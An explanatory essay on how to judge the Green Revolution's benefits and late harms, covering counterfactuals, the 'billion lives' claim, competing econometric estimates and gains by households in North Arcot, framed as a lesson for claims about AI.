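# Judging whether a transformative technology was beneficial when harms surface decades later: the Green Revolution and claims about AI

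## What was the Green Revolution, and what must be known before a technology can be called beneficial?

The Green Revolution was the spread of high-yielding varieties of wheat and rice, and later of other crops, through much of Asia and Latin America from the mid-1960s. A high-yielding variety (HYV) is one that breeders have selected to produce more grain per hectare, usually with more fertiliser and water than older varieties could use. Between 1965 and 1970, the wheat harvests of India and Pakistan each grew by more than half. Supporters credit the Green Revolution with ending the threat of famine in Asia. Critics blame it for polluted water, falling water tables and indebted farmers, and some doubt that it averted a famine at all. Researchers still dispute how much good it did and whether that outweighs the damage.

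The Green Revolution transformed how a large part of humanity got its food, and the long dispute over it makes it useful for thinking about artificial intelligence (AI). Norman Borlaug, the American breeder behind the new wheats, received the Nobel Peace Prize in December 1970, after about three big harvests, for "a well-founded hope" (Nobel Foundation, *Nobel Peace Prize 1970*). Researchers have had sixty years to check that hope against events, which nobody can yet do for AI. Stubblefield (2026), in *Borlaug Wheat and the Green Revolution*, has already used the same history to think about advanced nuclear reactors. The comparison with AI is loose in places, because public institutes bred the new varieties and farmers could save the seed and pass it on (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021, *Two Blades of Grass*), whereas private companies own most of the leading AI systems.

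### Short plants

Traditional wheat and rice plants are tall. When a farmer gives them a lot of nitrogen, the head of grain grows too heavy for the stem and the plant falls over, which breeders call lodging. In a flooded rice field, the fallen grain rots or rats eat it, according to *Rice Today*, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute. Lodging therefore limited how much fertiliser was worth buying. A short plant with stiff straw stays upright under the same dose. Borlaug (1970) reported in his Nobel lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, that a kilo of nitrogen gave about ten extra kilos of grain with the old tall varieties and twenty to twenty-five or more with the new ones.

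The short wheats came from Mexico. In 1943 the Mexican agriculture ministry and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, began a joint research programme. Mexico then imported more than half its wheat, and its fields averaged 750 kilos per hectare. To save time, Borlaug's team grew two generations a year, one near sea level in the north and the other at 2,500 metres, ten degrees of latitude further south. The days were getting shorter at one site and longer at the other, so the lines that did well at both were largely indifferent to day length. The team had not planned this, but it later allowed the Mexican wheats to grow in India and Pakistan.

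Once yields reached four and a half tonnes per hectare, the wheat tended to fall over (lodging), which limited further gains. From 1954 the breeders crossed their wheats with Norin 10, an extremely short Japanese variety, and in 1961 they released dwarf wheats that could yield nine tonnes per hectare under ideal conditions. Mexico had already been self-sufficient in wheat since 1956 because of earlier varieties, fertiliser and better farming practice.

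Rice followed a similar path. In 1960 the Ford and Rockefeller foundations and the Philippine government set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños. According to Gollin and colleagues, its breeders averaged more than 2,500 crosses a year in the early years, whereas India's national rice programme had been making a few dozen. They crossed a tall variety of Indonesian origin with a short one from Taiwan to produce IR8, which was ready by 1966 and matured fast enough for two and sometimes three crops a year. The Mexican work on wheat and maize also became an international centre, known by its Spanish acronym CIMMYT, in stages between 1963 and 1967. The donors wanted to relieve hunger, and during the Cold War they also feared that hungry peasants would turn to revolution.

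India and Pakistan tested the Mexican dwarf wheats from 1963 and imported a few hundred tonnes of seed in 1965. India bought 18,000 tonnes in 1966, and Pakistan bought 42,000 in 1967. By the 1969–70 season, these wheats and their descendants covered 55 percent of Pakistan's wheat land and 35 percent of India's. The name "Green Revolution" dates from March 1968, when William Gaud, head of the United States Agency for International Development, contrasted this green revolution with the Soviets' red one and the Shah of Iran's white one.

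### Seeds alone, or the whole package?

Neither Gaud nor Borlaug thought that seeds could do much by themselves. Gaud (1968) said in *The Green Revolution* that IR8 needed so much labour and material that it cost four times as much to grow as ordinary rice, and that farmers would try it only if they saw a profit. Farmers needed fertiliser. Pakistan had used 30,000 tons in 1960 and was expected to need 430,000 in 1969. Farmers also needed credit to buy it before the harvest, and dependable water, because heavy fertilising pays poorly in a dry field. Borlaug estimated that Indian farmers sank 70,000 private tube wells (narrow drilled wells with a pump) in a single season. To assure farmers that a large harvest would not ruin the price, governments promised to buy grain at a set rate. The United States increasingly made such reforms a condition of its food aid and loans. In later decades, several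 Indian states sold farmers the electricity for their pumps well below cost or gave it away.

Yields also depended on the farmer's skill and timing. In Borlaug's figures, a hectare that grew wheat in winter and rice in summer produced two and a half tonnes of grain a year under the old methods. With the new seed and heavy fertiliser, it produced twelve tonnes if the farmer sowed at the right time and seven if the farmer sowed late.

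Parts of the package were in place before Mexican seed arrived. According to The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened*, Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh, the heartland of the Indian wheat boom, already had canals, improved seed and farmers who owned their land. *The Wide Adaptation of Green Revolution Wheat* (Baranski, 2015) shows that Borlaug selected his wheats on fertile, irrigated plots, and that he and his colleagues then claimed, in many cases wrongly, that these wheats would also yield well on poor, rain-fed land. Governments also differed in what they subsidised. *Modern input promotion in sub-Saharan Africa*, which compares African subsidy programmes with earlier Asian policy, reports that in three of four Asian countries the state on balance taxed fertiliser at the height of the Green Revolution, and farmers bought it because it was profitable.

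"The Green Revolution" can mean the seeds or the whole package, and people who use the phrase do not always notice which they mean. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone argues in The Conversation's *The Green Revolution is a warning, not a blueprint* that Borlaug's wheats were not inherently more productive than many Indian ones and only responded better to fertiliser. He attributes India's wheat boom more to the higher price that the government began to pay, which led farmers to plant wheat in place of other crops. If Stone is right, the seeds did less than their reputation suggests, but the package may still have done a lot, since it included the higher price.

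Admirers can make the same mistake in the other direction. They may credit the seeds with the entire harvest but blame falling water tables on bad electricity policy, even though a good part of that harvest depended on the pumped water. Any assessment has to use the same definition of the Green Revolution for gains and losses. The wider definition is more useful because farmers seldom got the seeds' full yield without the rest of the package.

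### A billion lives

Borlaug's admirers often say that he saved a billion lives. World Food Program USA's *American Hunger Heroes* repeats the figure and calls it "no exaggeration". CIMMYT traces the billion-lives nickname to his 1970 Nobel Peace Prize, but his prize lecture doesn't give that number and refers only to the welfare of "millions". The figure probably comes from *Forgotten Benefactor of Humanity*, a January 1997 article in The Atlantic Monthly, in which the journalist Gregg Easterbrook wrote that the form of agriculture Borlaug preached "may have prevented a billion deaths". He gave no calculation for this, and the line under the article's title puts the lives saved at "literally millions". Later writers dropped the "may". The Mackinac Center, an American think tank, says the magazine "estimated" that Borlaug and the people he trained saved a billion human beings.

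Other estimates of the lives saved differ greatly. Econlib (2014) considers a billion an exaggeration, noting that India's population in 1971 was 548 million, and cites the lower figure of "hundreds of millions" from Borlaug's *New York Times* obituary. Stone says Borlaug saved nobody, a view that MPR News' *On Norman Borlaug* (2009) reported the week Borlaug died.

These writers give estimates ranging from a billion to zero because they are answering different questions. The slogan does not specify what the comparison is with, whose lives count, up to what date, or which effects to include.

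A *benefit claim* is a statement that a technology makes some group better off, by some date, than it would otherwise have been. An example is "By 1970 farmers who grew dwarf wheat under the recommended practices earned more per hectare than they would have with local varieties", for which Borlaug gave figures of 162 dollars against 37. A *verdict* is an overall judgement of whether a technology's benefits outweigh its harms, for instance that Punjab is better off for having adopted the new wheat, even after the damage to its water. The claim about farmers' income can be true even if the verdict on Punjab is negative.

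Any claim that a technology was beneficial needs a *counterfactual*, which is what would have happened if the technology had arrived later or not at all. For a farmer who switched to dwarf wheat in 1968, the counterfactual is what the same field would have produced that year, with the same rain, from the old seed. The field's 1966 harvest is a poor substitute because 1966 was a drought year, so the harvest would probably have risen by 1968 even with the old seed. Borlaug avoided this problem by measuring from the record crop of 1965. But output can also pass an old record because prices improved or farmers switched land from other crops, and Stone argues in The Conversation that India's total food grain output only returned to its earlier growth rate after the drought.

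The claim that the Green Revolution saved a billion lives is true only if a billion people would have died without it. Even Paul Ehrlich, the biologist whose bestseller *The Population Bomb* (1968) made mass famine seem certain, wrote of hundreds of millions starving in the 1970s. Without the new seeds, India could have reversed its policy of encouraging farmers to grow export crops such as jute while it took cheap American grain. Breeders in China were also looking for dwarf rice. Borlaug himself thought that importing seed in bulk had brought the benefits forward by three to five years, a real gain but much smaller than the difference between harvest and famine. Gollin and colleagues therefore base their main estimates on a ten-year delay, and call a world in which the Green Revolution never happened a "somewhat implausible counterfactual". The difference Borlaug made as an individual may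 be smaller still, since other people might have done the same work a little later. He described himself as one member of a vast team.

Borlaug was more careful than his admirers about whose lives count. In 1970 he warned that the term "green revolution" wrongly suggested that all crops and all farmers had gained. He said that only wheat, rice and maize had changed appreciably, mostly on irrigated land, while millet, sorghum and the pulses that poor people ate with their cereals had hardly changed. He added that any judgement must first establish "the point of view of the appraiser". He was thinking of well-fed city dwellers in rich countries, but the advice also applies within one village. *What is revolutionary about the Green Revolution?* (Institute of Development Studies, 2019) describes Panchali, a woman in her seventies in northern Tamil Nadu who had spent her life transplanting rice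 in other people's fields. She did not know the phrase "Green Revolution", but she remembered IR8 from a song in which it brings a household into debt and the farmer drinks poison. Her neighbour, who owned sixteen acres, recalled years when the dry district had almost turned into a river delta. Two memories are not enough to judge the region as a whole, but a count of lives saved would leave out the difference between them.

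The claim also needs a *time horizon*, the last date whose effects count towards the verdict. Borlaug set one when he told the Nobel audience that the new farming had given humanity "a breathing space" and, if fully implemented, could provide enough food for three decades. After that, he said, population growth would make the success "ephemeral" unless people curbed it. The choice of date also affects the arithmetic. India had fewer than a billion people in 1971, which is a good objection to the claim that Borlaug had saved a billion Indians by then, but a weak one to a claim about several countries up to 1997.

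We must still decide which effects to count. A tally of lives omits benefits as well as harms. Borlaug's own list of gains included brick houses, electric light, sewing machines and better bus services. The usual remedy is *cost-benefit analysis*, which adds up all gains and losses in one unit, usually money, to see whether the total is positive. For a new tube well, the analyst would compare the value of the extra grain with the cost of drilling and pumping plus the value of the water that neighbours can no longer reach.

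Early figures for the Green Revolution were much narrower. Gaud reported that each dollar a farmer in El Salvador spent on seed, fertiliser and insecticide returned between $3.50 and $7.50. Borlaug quoted an estimate that wheat research in Mexico had returned 750 percent a year. Gaud's figure covers only the farmer's own costs and income, so it would be the same even if the insecticide had poisoned local streams.

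Economists call that kind of damage an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside the decision that caused it. One example is fertiliser that washes off a farmer's field and kills the fish in another family's river. Stone writes in The Conversation that only 17 percent of the world's fertiliser ends up in food people eat.

Some costs are also hard to see because they accumulate. A *stock*, such as the groundwater under a farm, is something people build up or draw down over years, whereas a harvest is a yearly flow. A farmer can use groundwater to grow excellent crops every year until the well runs dry. *Late harm* is harm that becomes visible, or that somebody measures, long after people have adopted a technology. For example, a village might start growing three rice crops a year in the 1970s and find its wells failing forty years later. Annual accounts would have recorded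 the rice but not the loss of groundwater. Something similar happened in Panchali's village, where most farmers have given up the triple crop. They blame the dry wells partly on deep boreholes that came with new buildings, so even though the damage is visible, someone still has to work out how much of it the rice caused.

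## How much better off did it leave people than they would have been without it?

Estimates of what the Green Revolution achieved use quite different counterfactuals. In some, farmers in poor countries never replace their 1965 seeds. In others, better seeds arrive ten years late, a country's soil suits them less well, or India's harvests keep growing as they did before the drought of 1966. Depending on the counterfactual, the Green Revolution accounts for half of the developing world's income per head in 2010 or for none of it.

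### A world with the seeds of 1965

In *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, Evenson and Gollin (2001) asked how poor countries would have fed themselves in 1999 if breeders had given them no new crop varieties since 1965. For each of eleven crops, they multiplied the share of land that farmers had switched to modern varieties by the productivity gain from switching. They estimated that breeding alone added about one percent a year to farm output in Asia in the 1970s and 1980s, and a quarter of that in sub-Saharan Africa.

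They then removed these gains from a computer model of the world food market covering 18 commodities and 37 countries or country groups. Farmers in rich countries kept their own improvements. The model calculates the prices at which world supply of each crop would match demand, then uses them to estimate trade, cropland, calories available per person and the share of young children who are malnourished.

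Without the new varieties, food crops would have cost 35 to 66 percent more in 1999. The share of children under six who were malnourished would have been six to eight percentage points higher in the developing world, and 12 to 15 points higher in South Asia. Evenson and Gollin estimate that 32 to 42 million more children would have been malnourished. Yields and harvests in poor countries would have been lower, and people there would have had considerably fewer calories. But their food supply would have fallen by less than their harvests, because farmers in rich countries would have responded to the higher prices by growing more, and poor countries could have imported some of it, as far as they could pay.

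The ranges come from two assumptions about what would have been lost without the seeds. At the low end, Evenson and Gollin removed only the gains from breeding. At the high end, they also removed a quarter of all other productivity growth, assuming that some of it depended on the new varieties. So even within one model, the estimate depends on whether "the Green Revolution" means only the seeds or also some of the changes that came with them.

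In a second simulation, they kept the national breeding programmes and removed only the international centres, such as IRRI and CIMMYT. They assumed that national breeders would have made up for part of the loss by producing 25 to 50 percent more varieties than they did. On that assumption, 50 to 60 percent of the Green Revolution would have happened anyway. The estimate also depends on the starting date. *Green Revolution Counterfactuals* (Evenson, Rosegrant and colleagues, 2006) held seeds at their 1970 level instead. Dwarf wheat already covered more than half of Pakistan's wheat land by then, so that comparison leaves out the first boom.

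A simulation like this traces well how a poor harvest in one region spreads through prices and trade, but it cannot test whether breeding raised yields, because the modellers assume that from the start. The network that runs the international centres, now called CGIAR, commissioned the study and had an interest in the answer. Cheap food also does not benefit everyone. *Assessing the impact of the green revolution, 1960 to 2000*, the journal article reporting the study's results, adds that farmers benefited only where their costs fell by more than their prices.

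### Comparing crops, then countries

Twenty years later, Gollin and colleagues tried to measure the yield gain from historical records, using a method called *difference-in-differences*. Suppose a country's wheat yields rise by 60 percent in the two decades after dwarf wheat arrives, while yields of yams, which have no improved varieties yet, rise by 20 percent. Better roads and schools presumably helped both crops, so the method attributes only the difference of 40 percentage points to the new wheat. This is right only if wheat and yam yields would have risen at the same rate without the new seed.

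The records cover 90 developing countries between 1945 and 2010. Breeders released the first high-yielding wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, barley in 1979, cassava in 1984 and yams in 1990. Nobody made a serious effort to breed high-yielding varieties of nine minor crops, including quinoa, buckwheat and fonio. Gollin and colleagues compared crops only within the same country and the same year, so a drought or subsidy that affected all crops equally does not change the result. The international centres gave their seeds to every country at almost the same time, so the release date could not depend on a government's competence or a country's prospects.

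Before new varieties of a crop were released, its yields moved in step with those of other crops. Ten years after the release, yields were 9 percent higher than they would otherwise have been, and after forty years they were 75 percent higher. The gain built up slowly because farmers switched gradually and breeders kept releasing better varieties. Wheat and maize gained about 1.4 percent a year, and rice a little under 1.2 percent. Millet gained 0.2 percent a year, too little to distinguish from zero.

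These figures measure more than the effect of the seeds alone but less than the effect of the whole package. They include the extra grain farmers grew by putting more fertiliser on the new wheat because it responded well, but not the gain from a well that watered all their crops equally. The method could also overstate the gain. If a farmer moves fertiliser from millet to wheat, the wheat yield rises and the millet yield falls, and the method would attribute the whole gap to the new wheat. Gollin and colleagues adjust for the area each crop covers, which accounts for shifts of land but not of fertiliser.

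To get from crops to national income, they used a *shift-share* design. The "shift" is the estimated yield gain for each crop across the developing world, and the "share" is how much of a country's harvest, by value, came from that crop in 1961–64, before the new seeds arrived. For example, take a country that earned half its crop income from wheat and half from millet. At the estimated rates, new varieties would have raised its wheat yields by about 87 percent by 2010 and its millet yields by about 7 percent, so its predicted gain is 47 percent. The predicted gain for a country that grew only millet would be 7 percent. Across the real countries, the average was 44 percent.

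Finally, Gollin and colleagues compared countries' predicted yield gains with how much richer they became, allowing for the share of people who worked on farms. Countries with large predicted gains became richer than countries with small ones. Where half of all workers farmed, each one percent of predicted yield gain was associated with about 1.4 percent more gross domestic product (GDP) per head. They explain that the effect is larger than farming's share of the workforce would suggest because higher yields allowed people to leave farming for better-paid work, and because families had fewer children, so each worker supported fewer dependants. They attribute about a fifth of the income effect to the smaller families.

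The main reason to doubt this result is that countries growing wheat and rice may have been heading for faster growth anyway. Gollin and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference in income growth from 1950 to 1964 between countries that depended heavily on wheat, rice and maize and those that did not. The two groups began to diverge about ten years after 1965. Population was already growing faster in the wheat, rice and maize countries before 1965, which complicates the population result, but correcting for this makes the estimated effect larger.

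Other checks are less reassuring. Without rice in the calculation, the income effect falls by almost two thirds and is no longer distinguishable from zero. Gollin and colleagues reply that leaving out the most important crop is bound to weaken the result, and that the effect returns when they enter rice separately. The effect also roughly halves, and loses statistical significance, when they add countries that depend on oil and diamonds. They attribute this to Botswana and Equatorial Guinea, which became much richer from minerals while gaining little from new seeds. That is a sensible reason to exclude those two countries. The dependence on rice is harder to dismiss, because anything else that made rice-growing countries prosper could be mistaken for an effect of the new varieties.

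### The cost of a delay

Gollin and colleagues then used these estimates to calculate what the developing world would have looked like in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come later or not at all.

| Compared with what happened | Ten years late | Twenty-five years late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food-crop yields in 2010 | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| GDP per head in 2010 | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| GDP per head in 2010, today's least developed countries | −19% | −40% | −55% |
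| Population in 2010 | +223 million | +554 million | +935 million |
| Total GDP lost, 1965–2010 | $83 trillion | $167 trillion | $209 trillion |

The most striking numbers, in the last column, are also the least well supported. By 2010 the new varieties had reached every country in the sample, so there is no country without them to use for comparison. The calculation also assumes that nothing else would have replaced the missing growth, although commercial breeders or national institutes might well have produced similar seeds eventually. For these reasons Gollin and colleagues say the scenario "almost certainly overestimates" what research at the international centres was worth.

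Gollin and colleagues model a ten-year delay by assuming that new varieties would have contributed in 2010 what they really contributed in 2000. Under that assumption, the delayed world never catches up as long as breeding keeps making progress. But latecomers can sometimes copy what others have learned and move faster, in which case the loss would shrink over time. The length of the delay is also a guess. Gollin and colleagues think it would have been at least a decade and possibly much longer, while Borlaug thought that buying seed in bulk had gained only three to five years.

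In the simulation without the international centres, the Green Revolution starts on time but is only about 60 percent as large. If the centres had never existed, it might have been both later and smaller, and neither this simulation nor the calculation of a delay covers that case.

The $83 trillion is a total over 45 years, equal to about one year of world output, or 12 percent of what these countries produced in the period. Even a small fraction of it would far exceed what the centres spent on breeding. But the total counts only gains. Gollin and colleagues state that their figures leave out environmental damage, so a falling water table does not reduce the total. The figures also omit improvements in health and any effects through world food prices, so a full account could be higher or lower. The total is evidence about whether the Green Revolution was beneficial, but it cannot settle the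 question alone.

According to these estimates, the developing world would have had 935 million more people in 2010 if the Green Revolution had never happened. The new varieties reduced deaths among infants and adults, but they reduced births by more. The slogan that Borlaug saved a billion lives may still be true if it means deaths prevented, but nobody can infer that from the size of the population.

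### Land that suited the new seeds

Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about income. A rich country can afford more fertiliser and better irrigation, so high yields may result from high income rather than cause it. To isolate the effect of yields on income, he needed what economists call an *instrument*, something that raised yields but could not affect income in any other way.

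Moscona used estimates from the United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) of how much of each crop could grow in every square of land about nine kilometres wide. The FAO bases these estimates on temperature, sunlight and moisture, and gives one figure for traditional varieties and another for modern ones. Where the difference is large, farmers stood to gain a lot from the Green Revolution, whatever their government did. Moscona added up these differences for each country, counting a crop only from the year of its first high-yielding variety. He then used only the part of each country's actual yield growth that these totals predicted.

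He found no evidence that higher farm productivity raised income per head across 115 countries between 1960 and 1990. His best estimate is slightly below zero, and the margin of error allows for only a small gain. Countries that benefited more from the new seeds devoted more of their land to farming and had fewer people in towns, and the share of their workers in farming seems to have risen too.

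The effect on income varied with how much a country traded. Moscona had data on trade in 1960 for 72 countries. Higher farm productivity raised income in the quarter that traded least and lowered it in the half that traded most. To explain this, he draws on a theory by the economist Kiminori Matsuyama. In a country that trades little, demand for food is limited, so when each farmer grows more, some farmers can move to factory work. A country that trades freely can sell its extra grain abroad, so farming becomes more profitable and keeps its workers. Its factories then miss out on experience that would have made them more productive. The data don't fit the theory exactly, since the estimated loss is larger in the second most open quarter of countries than in the most open one.

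Moscona saw something similar inside India, where districts trade with one another. He compared 271 districts in 1961 and 1981. Where the new seeds raised productivity most, farm wages rose and more villages had roads, medical centres and middle schools. But manufacturing employment and the urban population fell relative to other districts.

The disagreement goes beyond income. Gollin and colleagues find that the new varieties moved people out of farming, while Moscona finds that they kept people in it. Theory alone cannot resolve this, because Gollin and colleagues agree that higher yields would push an open economy towards farming. Resolving it requires knowing how open the developing countries were and whether either method has isolated the effect of the seeds.

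Moscona gave his own reasons for the difference when he responded to a 2018 draft of the study by Gollin and colleagues. He objected that the draft relied on when farmers adopted the new varieties, since countries that were already doing well may have adopted them sooner. The 2021 version largely meets this objection by using release dates instead. He also argued that countries with different crops in the early 1960s may already have been on different paths. The check on the years before 1965 is some evidence against this, but it cannot rule out a difference that began later. Moscona remarks that foreign demand drove growth in South Korea and Taiwan. South Korea is in the sample of Gollin and colleagues, and rice accounts for a large part of their result. But when they repeated the analysis allowing for geography, earlier income and exposure to trade, the income effect remained.

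Their argument relies mainly on the release dates, which no single country controlled, and on the free distribution of the seed. They also warn that studies of small areas miss people who move from a village to a distant city. This warning applies to Moscona's study of Indian districts, where he found that migration mattered, but not to his comparison of whole countries.

Moscona's data end in 1990 and those of Gollin and colleagues in 2010, but this difference explains little, because Gollin and colleagues find almost the full income effect by 1990. The choice of countries may matter more, since only Moscona includes rich ones. His national-level estimates are also imprecise, because his instrument predicts actual yields only about as well as economists usually require at a minimum.

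For the developing world as a whole, the estimate by Gollin and colleagues seems the better guide, since they limited the sample to the countries the breeders had in mind and their yield results hold up under many checks. Still, the 17 percent figure is much less certain than it looks. Both studies may be partly right. Moscona suggests that large countries with little foreign trade weigh heavily in Gollin and colleagues' result, and he too finds signs of a gain in these countries. Because India and China contain a very large share of the people but count as only two countries in a comparison of nations, the average person could have gained even if the average country did not.

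### India's old trend

Glenn Davis Stone bases his case on a comparison with India's own past. After the drought, total grain output only returned to its earlier rate of growth. If he is right that the wheat boom came from a higher wheat price and a switch away from other crops, Indians got more wheat at the expense of those crops.

He is right to count all grains, since Gollin and colleagues confirm that farmers across the developing world moved land into crops with new varieties. But an unchanged growth rate would show that the Green Revolution added nothing only if output could have kept growing at the old rate without the new seeds, fertiliser and wells.

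A harvest can grow because farmers plough new fields or because they get more from each field. To the extent that India's earlier growth came from new fields, it could continue only while good land was still available. A steady rate of growth also becomes harder to sustain over time. At three percent a year, a harvest doubles in about 24 years, and by then farmers must add twice as many tonnes each year as they did at the start.

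Irrigation raises a different problem, since Indian farmers drilled wells partly because the new varieties made water and fertiliser more profitable. Borlaug's figure of 70,000 private wells in one season dates from the wheat boom itself. If a projection of the old trend assumes that farmers would have kept drilling at a growing pace whatever seed they had, it counts some of the Green Revolution's grain as grain that India would have grown anyway.

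Because of the drought, the result depends on which years are compared. Starting from 1966 makes the later growth look faster than it was, and ending the earlier trend line with the record crop of 1965 does the same for the earlier growth. A fair comparison needs several years in each period and, ideally, an adjustment for rainfall.

The agricultural economists Evenson and Gollin make a similar argument, objecting that many critics of the Green Revolution don't compare what happened with a realistic alternative. They ask whether poor countries would otherwise have reached a "pre-industrial utopia" in which a growing population fed itself with few inputs. They estimate that breeding added about one percentage point a year to the growth of harvests in Asia. If India was typical, the new varieties could account for a good part of the growth in its harvests even if that growth was no faster than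 before. Evenson and Gollin also date the largest gains from breeding to the 1980s and 1990s. Their Indian figures suggest that with only the first short rice varieties available, farmers would have planted them on about 35 percent of the suitable rice land. Later varieties, which resisted pests and disease better, raised the share above 80 percent. A test that covered only the years just after the drought would miss most of these gains.

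Their argument also has a weakness. Mantell (2003), reporting on their work for the news site SciDev.Net, quotes them as saying that it is "unclear what alternative scenario" could have met human needs with less environmental damage. That is a reasonable challenge to critics, but an alternative may have been possible even if nobody has worked it out. India, for example, could have raised the price of wheat and supplied more fertiliser without importing Mexican seed. None of the four comparisons isolates that case, which is the one most needed to test Stone's argument about prices.

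Moscona's Indian data offer some indirect evidence. Between 1957 and 1964, calories per hectare across all the main food crops grew no faster in districts whose land suited the new varieties than in other districts. From 1964 to 1981 they clearly grew faster there. A higher wheat price could explain part of this difference, since the same districts may also have been good places to expand wheat. Higher prices are a less likely explanation for the developing world in general, because Gollin and colleagues find that a crop's price tended to fall relative to others, by about one percent a year, after its first high-yielding variety came out. This is what one would expect if the seeds had made the crop easier to grow. However, their price data begin only in 1966, so they have no earlier prices for wheat, rice or maize.

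The district figures do not refute Stone's claim about the national total. If fertiliser and credit went to Punjab instead of to poorer districts, Punjab could pull ahead while India as a whole grew no faster. But the evidence makes it hard to believe that the old trend would have continued by itself.

### Without it, or ten years later

All four comparisons are compatible with the claim that, where farmers had enough water and fertiliser, the new varieties gave them more grain per hectare than the old ones would have. Stone himself accepts that Borlaug's wheats responded better to fertiliser. Poor countries probably also had more food in total, and paid less for it, than they would have with their 1965 seeds, though this is less certain. Estimates of whether they also became richer vary with the method and the country. The developing world as a whole probably gained, though the size of the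 gain is uncertain and some trading countries may have lost income.

Much of the remaining confusion comes from treating a world without high-yielding crops as the same comparison as a world that got them ten years later. Imagining a world without them is a reasonable way to judge how important they have been in history. But a foundation deciding in 1960 whether to pay for a rice institute needed to know how much sooner the seeds would come, and how much better they would be, if it paid. The two answers can differ greatly. Gollin and colleagues estimate that a ten-year delay would have reduced income per head in 2010 by a third as much as never having the new varieties at all. If other breeders had closed the gap quickly, the loss of income in 2010 might have been close to zero, although the delay would still have left families short of food in the 1970s.

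The choice of comparison also determines how much of the damage to count. If Indian farmers would have started pumping heavily in 1976 instead of 1966, then the early arrival of the Green Revolution is responsible for ten extra years of pumping, not the whole fall in the water table. A critic who weighs all the lost groundwater against the gains from those ten years is comparing the harm with a world where heavy pumping never started, but the gains with one where it started in 1976.

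## Who gained, who lost, and how should their gains and losses be added up?

Average income can rise while many people lose. In the 1970s several researchers concluded that the Green Revolution was leaving most of the rural poor worse off. The economist Keith Griffin argued this in *The Political Economy of Agrarian Change* (1974), and Andrew Pearse, who directed a United Nations research programme on the new varieties, took a similar view in 1980.

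*Green Revolution And After* (Harriss-White and Harriss, 2007) summarises Griffin's argument that large farmers had the cash to buy fertiliser and water for the new crops months before the harvest, while most small farmers either could not pay or borrowed on terms that would eventually ruin them. Other critics expected large farmers to use their profits to buy machines and their neighbours' fields, so that labourers would lose their work and tenants their land.

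Defenders of the Green Revolution pointed out that a farmer can buy seed and fertiliser for a tenth of a hectare as easily as for fifty hectares, and can get the same yield per hectare from them. Economists call such a technology *scale neutral*. Critics replied that it was not *resource neutral*, because a farmer with savings and a pump could get more out of the same seed. Both can be correct, so the practical question is whether small farmers got the fertiliser and water, and how soon.

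In most places researchers checked, small farmers adopted the new varieties about as fast as large ones. Hayami and Ruttan (1984), in *The Green Revolution: Inducement and Distribution*, cite a project that IRRI coordinated in 36 Asian villages. Small farmers lagged significantly in only one, an Indian village where a few farms were far larger than the rest. In three districts of Pakistan in 1969–70, Mexican wheats covered 73 percent of the wheat land on the smallest holdings and 79 percent on the largest. Yields, however, differed significantly between large and small farms in 8 of 32 villages. Tractors spread mainly on large farms, but that had begun before the new seeds arrived.

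### Ten years in North Arcot

Adoption rates alone cannot show whether poor people's incomes rose. The most detailed evidence on incomes comes from North Arcot, a poor rice-growing district in northern Tamil Nadu, the region where Panchali transplanted rice. Farms there averaged 1.2 hectares, and about a third of rural households had no land.

Researchers from Cambridge and Madras universities surveyed 11 villages in 1973–74 and found high-yielding rice on only 13 percent of the rice land, a third of the official figure. Harriss-White (2019) reports in *The Green Revolution and Poverty in Northern Tamil Nadu* that farmers who adopted the new rice and the labourers they hired both gained, but the farmers gained about twice as much. Larger farmers also had better access to cash, pumps and fertiliser, which is consistent with Griffin's argument.

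A second team went back to the same villages in 1982, when high-yielding rice covered more than 90 percent of the rice land. Hazell and Ramasamy report the results in *The Green Revolution Reconsidered* (1991). A severe drought spoiled the first year's survey, so the team repeated it in 1983–84 in the five villages with the least reliable water. The table gives average yearly household income in those five villages, in rupees at 1973–74 prices.

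| Household | 1973–74 | 1983–84 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landless labourers | 935 | 2,102 | +125% |
| Rice farmers with one hectare or less | 1,199 | 2,286 | +90% |
| Households outside farming | 1,187 | 1,837 | +55% |
| Rice farmers with more than one hectare | 2,764 | 3,268 | +18% |
| Farmers who grew no rice | 1,732 | 2,032 | +17% |

Small farmers had caught up with large ones. Their rice yields rose from 1.8 to 2.8 tonnes per hectare, while those of large farmers, many of whom already grew the new varieties in 1973, fell from 2.5 to 2.2 tonnes.

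These figures are weaker evidence against Griffin than they seem. Rainfall was 35 percent below average in the first year and 15 percent above it in the last, so incomes would have risen even with the old seed. The two teams interviewed different households, and the 1973–74 figure for large farms averages only five farms. Some farmers had switched to the new rice before the first survey, so the comparison misses part of its effect.

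To correct for the weather, Hazell and Ramasamy built a model of the district's economy and ran it twice with normal rain, once with the growth in farm output and once without. In the model, the Green Revolution raised the incomes of farmers and landless labourers by about 30 percent and those of households outside farming by about 20 percent. On that estimate, the Green Revolution accounts for only about a quarter of the labourers' 125 percent gain. The model depends on assumptions about how the local economy works, but its estimate is still a better guide than comparing a dry year with a wet one.

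An equal percentage gain for everyone still widens the gap in money between rich and poor. If every household in the table had gained 30 percent, a large farmer would have received about 830 rupees more and a landless labourer about 280. Someone who cares about poverty would welcome this result, but someone who cares about the gap might not.

### Why did wages rise?

Landless labourers could benefit only if they found more work, earned higher wages or paid less for food. In North Arcot, the average farm used 25 percent less hired labour in 1983–84 than ten years earlier, partly because of mechanical pumps and threshers. Men's real wages still rose by about 20 percent, and women's by about half as much.

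Wages can rise while hiring falls if fewer people offer to work. Hazell and Ramasamy found that families with large farms had almost stopped working for other farmers, which left more of the jobs to the landless. Other villagers had found work outside farming or moved away. Harriss-White and Harriss, who took part in both rounds of research, think wages rose more because of these changes and government programmes such as public employment than because of the new rice.

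Hazell and Ramasamy reply that some jobs outside farming existed only because farmers had more money to spend. They first estimated that each extra rupee earned in farming added 0.87 to 1.18 rupees to other incomes in the district, but Harriss-White notes that they lowered this to 0.6 or 0.7 in their final conclusions. The institute behind the study had an interest in the result because its founder, John Mellor, had proposed the theory that farm growth spreads this way. Harriss-White adds that men from higher castes could leave for the new jobs more easily than women and Dalits (the people at the bottom of the caste order), who mostly remained in casual farm work. An average for all labouring households does not show this difference.

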